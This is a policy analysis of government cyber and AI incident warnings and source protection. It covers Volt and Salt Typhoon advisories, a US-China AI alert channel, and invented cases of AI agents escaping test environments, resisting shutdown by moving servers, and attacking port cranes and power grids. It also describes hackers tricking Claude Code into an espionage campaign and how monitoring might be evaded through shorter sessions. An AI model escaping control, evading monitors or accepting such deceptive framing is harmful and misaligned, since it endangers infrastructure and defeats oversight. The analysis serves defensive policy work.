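On 24 May 2023, seven agencies from the Five Eyes countries published an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they said worked for the Chinese state. One of them was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks. The advisory's title, *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, refers to the group's main tactic of using tools already built into Windows. Intruders who do this leave few files to find because they bring no software of their own.

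The advisory therefore consists largely of commands the hackers typed. It also gives two known flaws they exploited, 11 file hashes, four rules for automated searches and a list of protective measures. One trace is a line of text that identifies a web browser. The hackers' version has three tabs and four spaces before the word "Gecko", which makes it useful to search for until they read the advisory and delete the extra spaces.

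Network administrators routinely type many of the commands that intruders use, so the agencies repeatedly warned readers about false alarms. A company without skilled staff might not be able to tell an intruder from its own technicians.

The advisory doesn't name or count the victims, or explain when or how anyone discovered the group. It also omits the attackers' internet addresses, which might not have helped much because the hackers sent their traffic through hijacked home and office routers near each victim. It credits private companies with identifying the activity on critical infrastructure networks and thanks 11 of them by name, so a reader could easily conclude that the companies had found everything.

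Press reports suggest otherwise. OODA Loop's *Microsoft, CISA, NSA, FBI and the Five Eyes on the PRC's Advanced* (2023) cites a *New York Times* account that American intelligence agencies and Microsoft had both detected the intruder around February. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure* reports that in 2022 US investigators approached Guam's power company, which sells about a fifth of its electricity to the US Navy, about unusual network activity. If both accounts are right, at least one important victim had a private warning months before the public one. Microsoft was a good cover source for the agencies because it really had detected the intruder.

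The editors replaced passwords and computer names in the commands with the word "REDACTED", but they may have left in a real timestamp. Some of the hackers' file names included the time at which a command ran, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Most examples show a placeholder or an evidently made-up time on the day of publication, but one has a number with seven decimal places that converts to 13 May 2022, 19:42:12 Universal Time. If that number is real, hackers with good records could look up whose network they were in at that second and learn which victim investigators had examined, though not necessarily anything about a secret source.

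China's foreign ministry called the report a patchwork "with a broken chain of evidence" and a disinformation campaign, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The complaint is fair about the link to the Chinese state, which the advisory asserts without proving. It is much weaker about the intrusions, because companies could check for them on their own computers. They could also remove the hackers without knowing who employed them.

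The agencies were more open about their evidence in a follow-up in February 2024. They based it primarily on what CISA and private companies had learned while helping victims in communications, energy, transportation and water, according to TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024). By then they had examined enough victims to describe where the knowledge came from, although "primarily" does not rule out other sources.

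### Salt Typhoon, 2025

In August 2025, 23 agencies from 13 countries issued *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, 2025). The activity it describes overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, a set of Chinese intrusions into telephone companies, internet companies and other targets. The stolen data could help Chinese intelligence follow people's communications and movements around the world.

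| | Volt Typhoon, May 2023 | Salt Typhoon, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated basis | Discoveries by private companies | Government and industry investigations |
| Flaws named | Two | Five, the oldest from 2018 |
| Main traces | Commands, file names and hashes | About 90 internet addresses, altered router settings and four file-transfer programs |
| Link to China | Asserted | Three Chinese companies named as suppliers to the military and the Ministry of State Security |
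| Omitted | Victims' names, attackers' addresses, how the discovery happened | Victims' names, how anyone connected the companies to the hacking |

CISA (2025) added that the investigations took place in several countries and continued through July. Most of the traces could plausibly have come from those investigations. A telephone company that examines its own router can see that somebody has opened an unusual port or added an address to the list of those allowed to connect.

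Naming the three companies was probably the riskiest part of the advisory for a source, because a victim's router wouldn't normally show who employs the hackers. The advisory says only that the operations "have been linked" to the companies, not who linked them or how. Defenders don't need the names, but publishing them may have embarrassed China or supported sanctions.

Attackers can also learn from an advisory what its writers don't know. The agencies admitted that they still had a "critical information gap" about how the hackers first got in, and asked victims for details. They also said they had seen no use of zero-day flaws, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. If the hackers had such a flaw, they could infer that it was still safe to use. The admissions were worth making, because victims are unlikely to send details if they think the government already has them.

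Recipients can also alert the intruders by how they respond to a warning. The advisory tells defenders to plan the order in which they will shut the intruders out, so that the first step doesn't tip them off. GCHQ's action-on rule handles a similar problem by making recipients ask permission before acting, but a public document can only give advice.

### A flaw in Windows, 2020

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw that the NSA had reported. The flaw let an attacker forge the digital certificates that Windows uses to check that a website or program comes from the organization it names.

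Many certificates rely on points on a mathematical curve. An organization picks a secret number *d* and multiplies a standard starting point *G* by it to get its public key, *Q* = *d* × *G*. Anyone can know *Q*, but calculating *d* from it is impractical. Windows checked that a certificate's *Q* matched one it trusted, but did not check that the sender had used the standard *G*. A forger could choose *Q* as the starting point and 1 as the secret number, since *Q* = 1 × *Q*. Windows would then accept the forger's signature as genuine.

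The NSA could report this flaw at almost no risk to a source, because it was in every copy of Windows 10 and any skilled person who studied the software could have found it. The report was also easier to check than almost all intelligence reports. Microsoft needed no further information, because its engineers could confirm the flaw by forging a certificate themselves.

The agency did give a general explanation. Anne Neuberger, then its cybersecurity director, told reporters that its experts examine software the government plans to use, and that they had evaluated the flaw and turned it over. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA* notes that it was unclear how long the agency had known. PortSwigger's *What triggered intel agency's disclosure of flaw that undermines internet trust?* raises another open question in its title. The NSA could have found the flaw in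 a routine review or seen somebody else using it.

People had reason to ask when the NSA had found the flaw. In 2017, criminals and hostile governments used a stolen NSA tool, which exploited a different Windows flaw, to attack computers around the world. An agency that uses flaws to spy has a motive to delay reporting them. The NSA protected its methods by withholding the date, but this also prevented outsiders from judging whether it had waited too long.

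Neuberger said the agency had never before allowed a company to credit it publicly for a flaw. The credit probably made people take the update more seriously, much as a confidence level would. CISA ordered civilian agencies to install it within 10 days. But news of an important update had begun to spread before the release. ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020) quotes a security analyst who told people the day before to install the next day's updates promptly and "call it a hunch".

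A software fix also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions, so attackers can target users who are slow to install it. This risk falls on users rather than the intelligence source, and it is the same no matter who found the flaw.

By 2022 such reports had become fairly routine. The NSA told software makers about dozens of zero-day flaws that year, including another cryptographic flaw in Windows that it reported jointly with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

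### The Traffic Light Protocol

Not every warning is ready for the public. When security teams share something sensitive but unclassified, they often mark it with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of four labels that tell recipients how far they may pass it on. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines them. (FIRST is an international forum of teams that respond to computer attacks.)

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only. At a meeting, that means the people present.
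- **TLP:AMBER** lets recipients share with people in their own organization and its clients who need to know. AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** lets them share within their community, such as security specialists in the same industry, but not publicly.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit. The Salt Typhoon advisory carries this label.

A sender can add further restrictions, and, as with ORCON, a recipient who wants to share more widely must get the sender's explicit permission. TLP otherwise has little in common with release markings such as ORCON and NOFORN, which apply within a system of clearances, appointed officials and criminal penalties. FIRST states that TLP "is not a formal classification scheme". TLP has no rules on encryption or storage, and FIRST doesn't intend the labels to override freedom of information laws. A recipient who breaks the rules mainly risks being excluded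 from future sharing.

The informality of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) makes it useful across borders. Kopriva (2022), in *TLP 2.0 is here*, points out that organizations classify information in different and sometimes incompatible ways, so a British "Official" document and a company's "Internal" one may be hard to exchange. Both sides can understand AMBER without comparing rulebooks. REL TO names the governments that may have a report, while TLP labels define the audience by its relationship to the recipient, regardless of country.

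The people a label allows a recipient to tell don't always include everyone who needs the warning. Suppose the port receives an AMBER warning about its cranes, and only the cranes' manufacturer can write the fix. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organization. The manufacturer is the port's supplier, not its client, so the port would have to ask permission before telling it.

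A TLP label also can't make classified information shareable. Officials have to sanitize or downgrade the information first, and the label then governs how recipients may share what is left. The protocol doesn't protect a source from a dishonest recipient either, because that person can forward a RED message as easily as a CLEAR one. An agency should therefore send under RED only information whose leak it could tolerate.

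### Late, or short of context

Companies have long complained that government warnings arrive late or without enough explanation to be useful. MeriTalk's *NSA Cyber Official Discusses Cyber Partnerships* reports that Morgan Adamski, then head of the NSA's collaboration center, acknowledged that "partnership" sometimes meant the government pushing out information without any context.

Auditors have criticized the automated service that CISA uses to send indicators to companies and other agencies. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of what it sent. A second audit, in 2024, found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One reason was that a major federal contributor had stopped sending them because of security concerns. Volume is a poor measure of usefulness,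 since outdated indicators are of little use, but a drop that large suggests that the service depended on very few contributors.

The Salt Typhoon advisory gives some support to the complaint that warnings come late. The agencies first observed several of the internet addresses it lists in August 2021, four years before publication. They warned that the hackers might no longer be using them and advised readers to check each address before blocking it. The agencies may not have known what they were seeing until later, so the dates don't prove that anyone withheld a warning for four years. Old addresses still help defenders search old records, but they are much less useful for blocking new intrusions.

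A warning can also be prompt but too vague. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The warnings caused so much confusion that experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they agreed that businesses should switch to new encryption quickly (Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

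In this case the agencies revealed roughly who their source was but withheld most of the details. They may have been right to withhold them, since describing a weakness in encryption before people can replace it would help attackers. But a bank's security chief couldn't tell from "some cryptographic systems" whether hers were affected. The NSA's accompanying guidance was more useful because it listed the encryption methods that operators of those government networks should find and remove. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the day before, was also clearer. It named five AI-driven attack tools and stated that CISA had responded to incidents involving them.

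The agencies' main reply to the complaints is that they now work with companies directly. Nextgov's *Enhanced Information Sharing With Industry Key to Deterring Digital Threats* (2023) reported that Joyce described the collaboration center's job as getting secrets "sanitized to the point they can be actioned". He told an audience at Fordham University that a company might have one or two people with clearances, but that the people who could fix the problem probably had none (Fordham Now's *Hackers Use AI to Improve English, Says NSA Official*). In a conversation, a technician can also ask what an address was doing and get context that a longer list of addresses wouldn't provide.

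The NSA counted more than 10,000 such exchanges in 2022 with over 300 partners, whose products and services reached an estimated two billion devices. These figures measure activity, not results. Direct partners were about one in a thousand of the more than 300,000 companies in the US defense industry, but their coverage was wider than that ratio suggests. They included prime contractors that account for 80% of the Pentagon's acquisition spending, and a large cloud provider can protect thousands of customers after a single conversation.

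There is less evidence about whether warnings keep hackers out. Kristina Walter, who later ran the center, said Volt Typhoon had been "not successful" at persisting in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *NSA*. She may be right, but the hackers specialize in leaving few traces, so they may still be inside networks that look clean. Nobody appears to have compared networks whose operators were warned with similar networks whose operators weren't.

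The NSA can check whether its warnings work in a way that outsiders can't. Adamski said the agency's signals intelligence gives it feedback "directly from our adversaries, too". Its analysts can presumably intercept hackers' complaints that a tool has stopped working. That would be very good evidence that a warning had worked, but the NSA could hardly publish it.

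## How would a government learn of an AI incident, and what would its warning reveal?

A company that receives a cyber warning is usually on the same side as the government that sends it, but a warning about an AI incident might have to go to the Chinese government. What that warning revealed would depend mostly on the detection route, meaning how the sending government learned of the incident.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

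Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that he called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security and said the two leading AI powers should become more transparent to each other. The Chinese state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". A day later, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

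It accepted within the week. On 25 September, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House said the two countries had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), so the channel isn't limited to unusually powerful systems. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the name, but the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to "AI incidents".

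Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to the Treasury's text, he said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel so that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the text.

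The word "its" most naturally refers to the sender's own models, so Washington would tell Beijing when an American model had gone wrong. Such an alert might embarrass an American company, but it wouldn't reveal any spying on China. If Washington learned that a Chinese developer had lost control of a model, Bessent's description wouldn't obviously cover the warning, though the White House's looser phrase, "SI incidents", would.

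Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

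Berkowitz noted in September that the U.S. and Chinese governments hadn't explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. By 17 November they still hadn't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The closest they have come to setting a deadline is Bessent's word "promptly". Neither government appears to have published operating rules since then.

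Confidential rules may exist, and some vagueness is normal this early. But an official who has never dealt with her counterpart will find it hard to tell whether a vague message is a sincere warning, a complaint or an attempt to find out what she knows. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face a crisis.

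### What an alert would have to say

Researchers at two nonprofit groups, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, have drafted criteria that could fill part of this gap. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sorts incidents into three classes. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that it needs no international response. The researchers wrote the criteria for AI incidents in general, not for the US-China channel.

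Suppose that an AI agent gets out of a developer's test environment, copies itself onto rented servers and breaks into the networks that run cranes at several ports, including Port Averill. The agent and its developer are as invented as the port. To let a recipient apply the eight criteria, an alert would have to contain roughly this:

| Criterion | What the alert would say |
|---|---|
| AI causation | An AI agent is carrying out the intrusions, and the sender is fairly sure of this |
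| Scope | The agent is not a military system or in another excluded field |
| Immediate escalation | The developer has lost control of the agent |
| Pattern | Intrusions at three other ports have the same cause |
| Harm | Cranes have stopped at one port, and nobody is hurt |
| Spread across borders | The agent runs on servers in several countries, so stopping it needs their help |
| Irreversible harm | None so far |
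| Near miss | Other agents built the same way could also get out |

The sender wouldn't need all eight answers. Three kinds of event count as "escalate" regardless of how much harm has been confirmed: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer losing control of an AI system. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. An automatic trigger also helps protect sources, because the sender can leave out the victims and the damage.

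Warnings about other incidents need more explanation. To qualify as "escalate" by the ordinary path, an incident must have caused severe harm and be spreading across borders. Small incidents with a shared cause can qualify together, but then the sender has to describe the earlier ones too. In the port case, a rival would learn from that description which other intrusions the sender knew about.

The researchers tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

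- **Escalate:** a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used an AI programming tool; sexualized deepfakes that users made with the Grok chatbot, at about 6,700 images an hour at the peak; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign that used AI to write fake news; and a network of more than 280 websites that planted disinformation in the material from which AI models learn.
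- **Alert:** an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work.
- **Discard:** an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets, and a school shooting by a user whose violent conversations OpenAI had allegedly flagged without alerting the authorities.

The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events in which AI had an obvious role, and less well for harm that builds up slowly across many people. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached "severe" in any category of the scale, so rating them "escalate" seems to have depended partly on the researchers' judgment. The test covered only ten incidents, which the researchers chose and scored themselves, so it is better evidence of where such criteria are likely to fail than of how often they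 would succeed.

The ricin case matters most for sanitization. The framework discards it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Suppose a government knows from an intercept that a chatbot helped the plotters, but cuts everything from its warning that would show how it knows. A foreign official applying the first criterion might then discard the warning. To prevent this, the sender has to give some reason for thinking that AI was responsible, and that reason often comes from the secret source.

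The framework has no military exclusion of its own but follows those in existing rules. The United States and China haven't said whether their new channel covers military AI. ABC News reported that they agreed at the September summit to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An officer who learns of a runaway military system might therefore not know which channel to use.

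### Six ways to learn of the same incident

Every detection route in the port case could support the same short warning:

> An AI agent is using a flaw in remote-login software to break into the networks that control port cranes. Ports should update the software and look for unfamiliar accounts.

The trouble starts with the next sentence, which the recipient will want and the sender may regret. These examples are all invented.

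| Detection route | A sentence that probably came from this route | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | "The agent began looking for outside servers after it failed a task twice" | What the developer records and which behavior it notices |
| Government's own test | "The model got out in 7 of 20 trials with its safeguards off" | Which models the government can test, and with what access |
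| Forensics at a victim | "It entered the crane controller at 02:14 through a maintenance account" | Which port asked for help, and what records it keeps |
| Partner service | "It has rented 40 servers from a company in a third country" | Which other government may be helping |
| Open sources | "A crane operator posted a video of the cranes moving by themselves" | Very little |
| Secret collection | "The developer's director told staff on Tuesday not to inform the ministry" | That somebody can read or hear what the director tells staff |

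A real case illustrates the developer's report. For the other five routes, the warnings described below are hypothetical.

### The developer's report

Gomez and colleagues found that for most types of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger before it does harm. The developer also has the least institutional incentive to report it. A government that relies on developers may therefore learn of the danger late or not at all.

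The law only partly corrects this. The researchers read both the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, as mostly requiring a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. In the port case, a developer that saw its agent leave but didn't know about the cranes might have no legal duty to tell anyone.

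The hacking campaign among the ten incidents was discovered this way. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that it had detected suspicious activity on its own service that September. It blamed a group it called GTG-1002 and was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

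That percentage could hardly have come from a victim. A hacked company can see what the intruders did on its network, but not what they typed to the model, how often a person stepped in, or that they had persuaded the model it was helping with legitimate security testing. Anthropic's report covered all of these. A warning that includes such details points to the provider's records as the source, even if it doesn't name the provider.

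Anthropic did not need to hide where its information came from, because it is known to run Claude. But it revealed something about its monitoring when it said that the sustained nature of the attack had eventually triggered detection. A careful hacker could conclude that shorter sessions, spread over more accounts, would go unnoticed for longer.

Security researchers complained that the report gave few technical details and no indicators of compromise for other companies to search for. The complaint was mostly fair, because readers had to take the main claims on trust, and Anthropic had to correct a statement that the model had made thousands of requests per second. File hashes might not have helped much, because the hackers relied mainly on widely available tools. The internet addresses they used might have helped more, but publishing them would also have shown the hackers which of their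 servers Anthropic had found.

The US-China channel, as Bessent described it, would have called for Washington to alert Beijing because an American model was involved, but Anthropic believed the Chinese government was behind the hacking. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it found them. An alert on the first day could have helped the hackers protect the accounts Anthropic had not yet found. Once Anthropic had closed the accounts, an alert would have told the hackers little, because they could see that they had lost access.

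### A government's own test

A test can cause an incident as well as detect one. Suppose a British government institute, testing an American model, gives it internet access and switches off its safeguards against hacking. The model plants malicious code in the software that runs Port Averill's cranes, and the manufacturer removes the code before any port installs it.

Other governments could protect their ports with a very short warning that named the software and described the malicious code. The manufacturer could have supplied all of that information, so the warning needn't mention a test.

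A warning about the model would have to reveal much more. Recipients would need to know that the safeguards were off to judge whether the model was likely to do the same in ordinary use, but that detail would also tell a rival what access the institute has to an American company's models. The access would be less sensitive if the developer had published the model's weights, because anyone could then download the model and test it.

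The institute could also rerun the test with different instructions to learn how often the model attacks and what makes it stop. Only someone who could rerun the test would know these results, and they would probably be the most useful findings for other developers. But sharing them means describing the scenario, and a developer that knows the scenario can train its model to pass without making it safer.

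The incident would probably count as a near miss under Gomez and colleagues' criteria and get an "alert". It isn't clear who would send it. The model is American and the test was British, so Bessent's description suggests that the US government would. It would need the British government's consent to pass on anything it had learned from the institute.

### Traces at a victim

If Port Averill finds the agent in its own network, its technicians can collect login times, commands and the names of altered accounts, and give them to the government. The government can then warn others without revealing any secret access, because evidence often comes from victims. The main risk is to the port, which may not want a rival to know that its cranes were vulnerable. An exact time such as 02:14 would identify the port to anyone who had the agent's records, much as the timestamp in the Volt Typhoon advisory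 might have identified a victim.

This route is weakest at establishing whether an AI incident has happened at all. Commands that arrive faster than anyone can type suggest software, but that could be an AI agent or an ordinary hacking program. Technicians might recognize an agent if it changes plan when something fails or leaves notes for itself, but they would rarely be able to tell whose model it was.

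The coding agent that attacked a software maintainer is an example of this difficulty. Everyone could read what the agent had published, but Gomez and colleagues list its operator and underlying model as unidentified. A government in that position couldn't tell whether the incident involved "its models". If the channel covers only those, neither side would have a duty to speak.

### Partners and public sources

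Suppose that a partner service in a small third country notices the agent renting servers there and tells Washington. The partner has to agree before Washington can warn Beijing, and it may have more to lose than Washington does. If the warning gives the number of servers or names the company that rents them out, Chinese officials could suspect that the company or its government is cooperating with the Americans. They might then pressure that country in ways they would hesitate to pressure the United States. The greatest damage could be to the partnership, as with the Japanese listeners in 1983.

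A warning that leaves out the country may still reveal it. If an agent rents servers in only two countries, and Washington has already reported what it found in one of them, investigators can work out that the unnamed country is the other.

A public video of the cranes carries far less risk. Washington can send the link, and Chinese officials can watch the video themselves without having to trust the sender. But a warning that cites a post with a dozen views reveals that somebody is monitoring that site closely. If Chinese officials control the site, they may also have the post removed.

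Public evidence can reveal patterns that developers miss. Gomez and colleagues point out that national intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors identified the Russian influence campaign, and that even complete data from every AI developer would not have shown the pattern. Mixing public and secret sources makes a warning harder to draft, because an analyst who has read both the newspapers and the intercepts may not remember which first linked two websites.

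### Inside a foreign developer

In the most sensitive case, American intelligence has secret access to a Chinese developer or ministry and learns through it that the developer has lost control of an agent. Washington would have a strong reason to warn Beijing, since the agent could reach American ports within hours. But it would be telling Beijing about events inside China, which ODNI's criteria generally don't allow without the director's approval.

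Here the recipient already has the evidence or can demand it. Chinese investigators could compare the warning with the developer's logs, its internal messages and the list of people who attended Tuesday's meeting. If the warning gives the number of running copies of the agent as 40, and an early message gave the same number before engineers corrected it to 52, the investigators will look for whoever read that message. A copied error can identify the source document better than an accurate figure, which might have come from several places.

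The warning's timing could be just as revealing. If it arrives two hours after the agent escapes, while the cranes are still working normally, the information can't have come from a victim. Chinese officials could then narrow the source to the rented servers, the developer or someone else who was watching. A warning sent two days later, after ports in several countries had reported trouble, could have come from almost any source.

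The developer may have hidden the escape from its own government. Beijing might then be grateful for the news and punish the director, but it would probably still look for the source. An engineer who had leaked nothing could come under suspicion just for objecting to the cover-up.

A rival could also suspect the sender's motives. Access that let a government detect an escaped agent would probably also expose training methods and unreleased models. Chinese officials would have trouble believing that the Americans had broken into a leading Chinese AI company only to look for accidents. They might shut off the access and conclude that the new channel had been a cover for commercial espionage.

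Regular warnings would create another risk, because the recipient could also learn from the incidents that drew no warning. Suppose that Washington had warned Beijing about four of the last five incidents at Chinese developers. Chinese security officials could look at what was different about the fifth, perhaps that it happened in a laboratory with no outside network connection, and move their most sensitive work there. They could also plant a record of an invented incident in one laboratory's files and see whether the Americans mentioned it, as the organizer did with his gates.

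## Which techniques would protect the source of an AI incident warning?

No government appears to have warned another about an AI incident it had detected in secret, so nobody has tested these techniques on such a warning. The verdicts in this table are inferences from older practice, mainly wartime intelligence, diplomatic warnings and cyber advisories. "Good" means that a rival who studied the warning would probably still see several possible explanations for how the sender knew.

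| Technique | Developer's report or government test | Victim's records or partner service | Secret collection | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tearline | Good, because defenders rarely need the monitoring or test details | Good for a victim; a partner also has to consent | Good only if other people could have known the remaining facts | Cyber advisories, and Reagan's 1986 speech |
| Release marking | Works only if the recipient honors it | Works only if the recipient honors it | Useless with a rival | The 2017 laptop disclosure |
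| Writing for release | As good as a tearline | Slightly better than a tearline if the writers add public facts | As good as a tearline | Cyber advisories |
| Paraphrase | Hides the wording of logs | Hides little | Hides the speaker's words but not the facts | Experiments with paraphrased interviews |
| Reduced precision | Good, but other developers lose the test results | Good if the writers drop exact times and server numbers | Often the best choice when time is short | Orders based on Ultra |
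| Downgrading | No protection by itself | No protection by itself | No protection by itself | The Cuban photographs |
| Cover source | Seldom necessary | Good if a second victim has the same traces | Good if it is real and turns up in time | The Zimmermann telegram |
| Emergency release | No protection, and haste adds risk | No protection, and haste adds risk | No protection, and haste adds risk | Written rules only |

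The table leaves out open sources because a warning based on a public video seldom needs protection.

Release markings, downgrading and emergency release affect who may read a warning and how soon, but they don't change what a reader can work out from it. If an official downgrades a report whose facts point to a single telephone call, more people can trace those facts to the call.

Tearlines should work well for warnings that come from developers, tests and victims, because defenders don't need most of the sensitive details. A power company can turn off a vulnerable login page without knowing how a developer monitors its models. Secret collection is harder to protect, because the useful facts may have only one possible source, and sharing them would reveal it.

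### A warning about a power grid

Suppose that grid operators in many countries use a program called Ampline 6 to open and close circuit breakers from a distance. Corvane, an AI company in Kelland, has lost control of an agent that is breaking into power companies through Ampline. Some of them are in Maravia, which is friendly to the United States. (All these names are invented.) An American agency learns of this on 2 June by listening to Corvane's internal calls, and its officers write a full report:

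> (TS) Through covert access to Corvane's call system, we heard an engineer tell the operations director on 2 June that the company had lost control of an AI agent. Corvane has not told Kelland's government.
>
> (S) Since 30 May the agent has probably been using an unreported flaw in the remote-login page of Ampline 6 to enter grid operators' networks. It has created 31 maintenance accounts, some of them at Norlight Power and Dunmere Electric in Maravia. It has not opened any breakers. When engineers shut down some of its servers, it moved to others. We have moderate confidence because the engineer is in a position to know, but we have no second source.

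They attach a tearline:

> (U) An AI agent is probably using an unreported flaw in the remote-login page of Ampline 6 to enter grid operators' networks. Operators should turn off remote login, look for maintenance accounts created since late May, and have crews ready to work breakers by hand. Blocking the agent's servers may not stop it, because it can move to others. We know of no outages. Our confidence is moderate. The source is potentially credible.

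A nervous reviewer then cuts the tearline down to this:

> (U) Artificial intelligence may pose a growing risk to critical infrastructure. Operators should review their security and remain alert.

| Version | What Maravia can do | What Maravia can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Go straight to Norlight and Dunmere, protect every other Ampline site, and ask Kelland to make Corvane act | The Americans listen to Corvane's calls, and may listen to companies in Maravia too |
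| Tearline | Protect every Ampline site and search all of them for the accounts | Somebody has seen the agent at work, perhaps a victim, a server company, the developer or a spy |
| Stripped too far | Nothing it wasn't already doing | The Americans may know more than they are telling |

The main detail the tearline leaves out for Maravia is the names of the two companies. If 40 companies in the country use Ampline, all 40 have to search, and some may do it badly because they doubt the warning applies to them. They also have to send staff to substations while remote login is off. These drawbacks are tolerable to protect the source, at least while the breakers are still closed. If the agent started opening them, the officers would have a good case for adding the names.

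The shortest version protects the source almost perfectly but tells Maravia's officials little they can use. It might even do harm, because they may take the next American warning less seriously. If the power fails that week, they will also want to know what Washington withheld.

The US rules also make it harder to include the names, because intelligence about a recipient's own country generally needs approval from the Director of National Intelligence. A sentence about intruders at Norlight is arguably intelligence about Maravia, but one about a flaw in Ampline probably isn't. An officer in a hurry can avoid the question of whether approval is needed by writing about the software.

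### If the recipient is a rival

If the recipient is a rival of the United States whose power companies also use Ampline, it can take the same precautions as Maravia, but it might also exploit the flaw. Its hackers would know from the tearline which page of which program to examine, and until Ampline's maker issues a fix, they could use what they find to attack any grid that uses Ampline.

The officers can leave out the word "unreported" and ask the maker to start work on a fix before they send the warning. They can't avoid mentioning remote login, because their advice is to turn it off.

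The officers could mark the rival's copy as releasable to that country alone, but this would achieve very little. Maravia respects American markings because it wants to keep receiving American intelligence. A rival might immediately trade the warning to Kelland for something it wanted. ODNI's criteria normally require confidence that this won't happen, so the officers would have to justify an exception. They should assume that Corvane will read whatever they send.

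Publishing the warning may then be simplest. If the text is safe enough for a rival to read, it is probably safe for everyone else, and Corvane would have less reason to wonder why Washington chose to tell that government. A published warning would also reach power companies in countries nobody had thought to warn, but criminals would read it too.

A rival may suspect that the warning is a trick to get its grid operators to turn off their remote controls. The line about maintenance accounts helps because the rival can search for those accounts without trusting the Americans. If it finds one, it no longer needs to know the source. But if it finds none, it may conclude that the warning was false when the agent just hadn't reached its grid yet.

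### If the recipient is the country where the agent runs

Kelland's government can do more than any other. It can order Corvane to hand over its records, close the accounts that pay for the agent's servers and find the remaining victims. It can also compare the warning with everything Corvane's staff wrote and said that week.

Several phrases that were fairly safe in Maravia are dangerous in Kelland. A power company can rarely tell an AI agent from an ordinary hacking program, so the words "an AI agent" suggest that the sender knows something from the developer. "Since late May" suggests that the sender knows when the agent got out. The sentence about moving to other servers is the worst, because it describes how the agent responded to Corvane's attempt to stop it, which few people outside the company would know about. A safer version would be:

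> (U) An automated intruder is probably using a flaw in the remote-login page of Ampline 6 to enter grid operators' networks. Operators should turn off remote login and look for recently created maintenance accounts.

Kelland's power companies could use this warning as well as any other country's could. But Kelland's government still wouldn't know that Corvane had lost control of the agent, which is the fact that only it could act on. Protecting the source this way loses most of the benefit of telling Kelland.

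The best way around this is probably to warn Maravia first. If technicians at Norlight find the accounts, their records may show the addresses of the servers the agent used. Maravia can send those addresses to Kelland and ask who rented the servers, and the police can follow the payments to Corvane. All of this evidence is real and comes from a victim. But the technicians may miss the accounts. Even a quick exchange between two governments could also take days, during which the agent can enter more networks.

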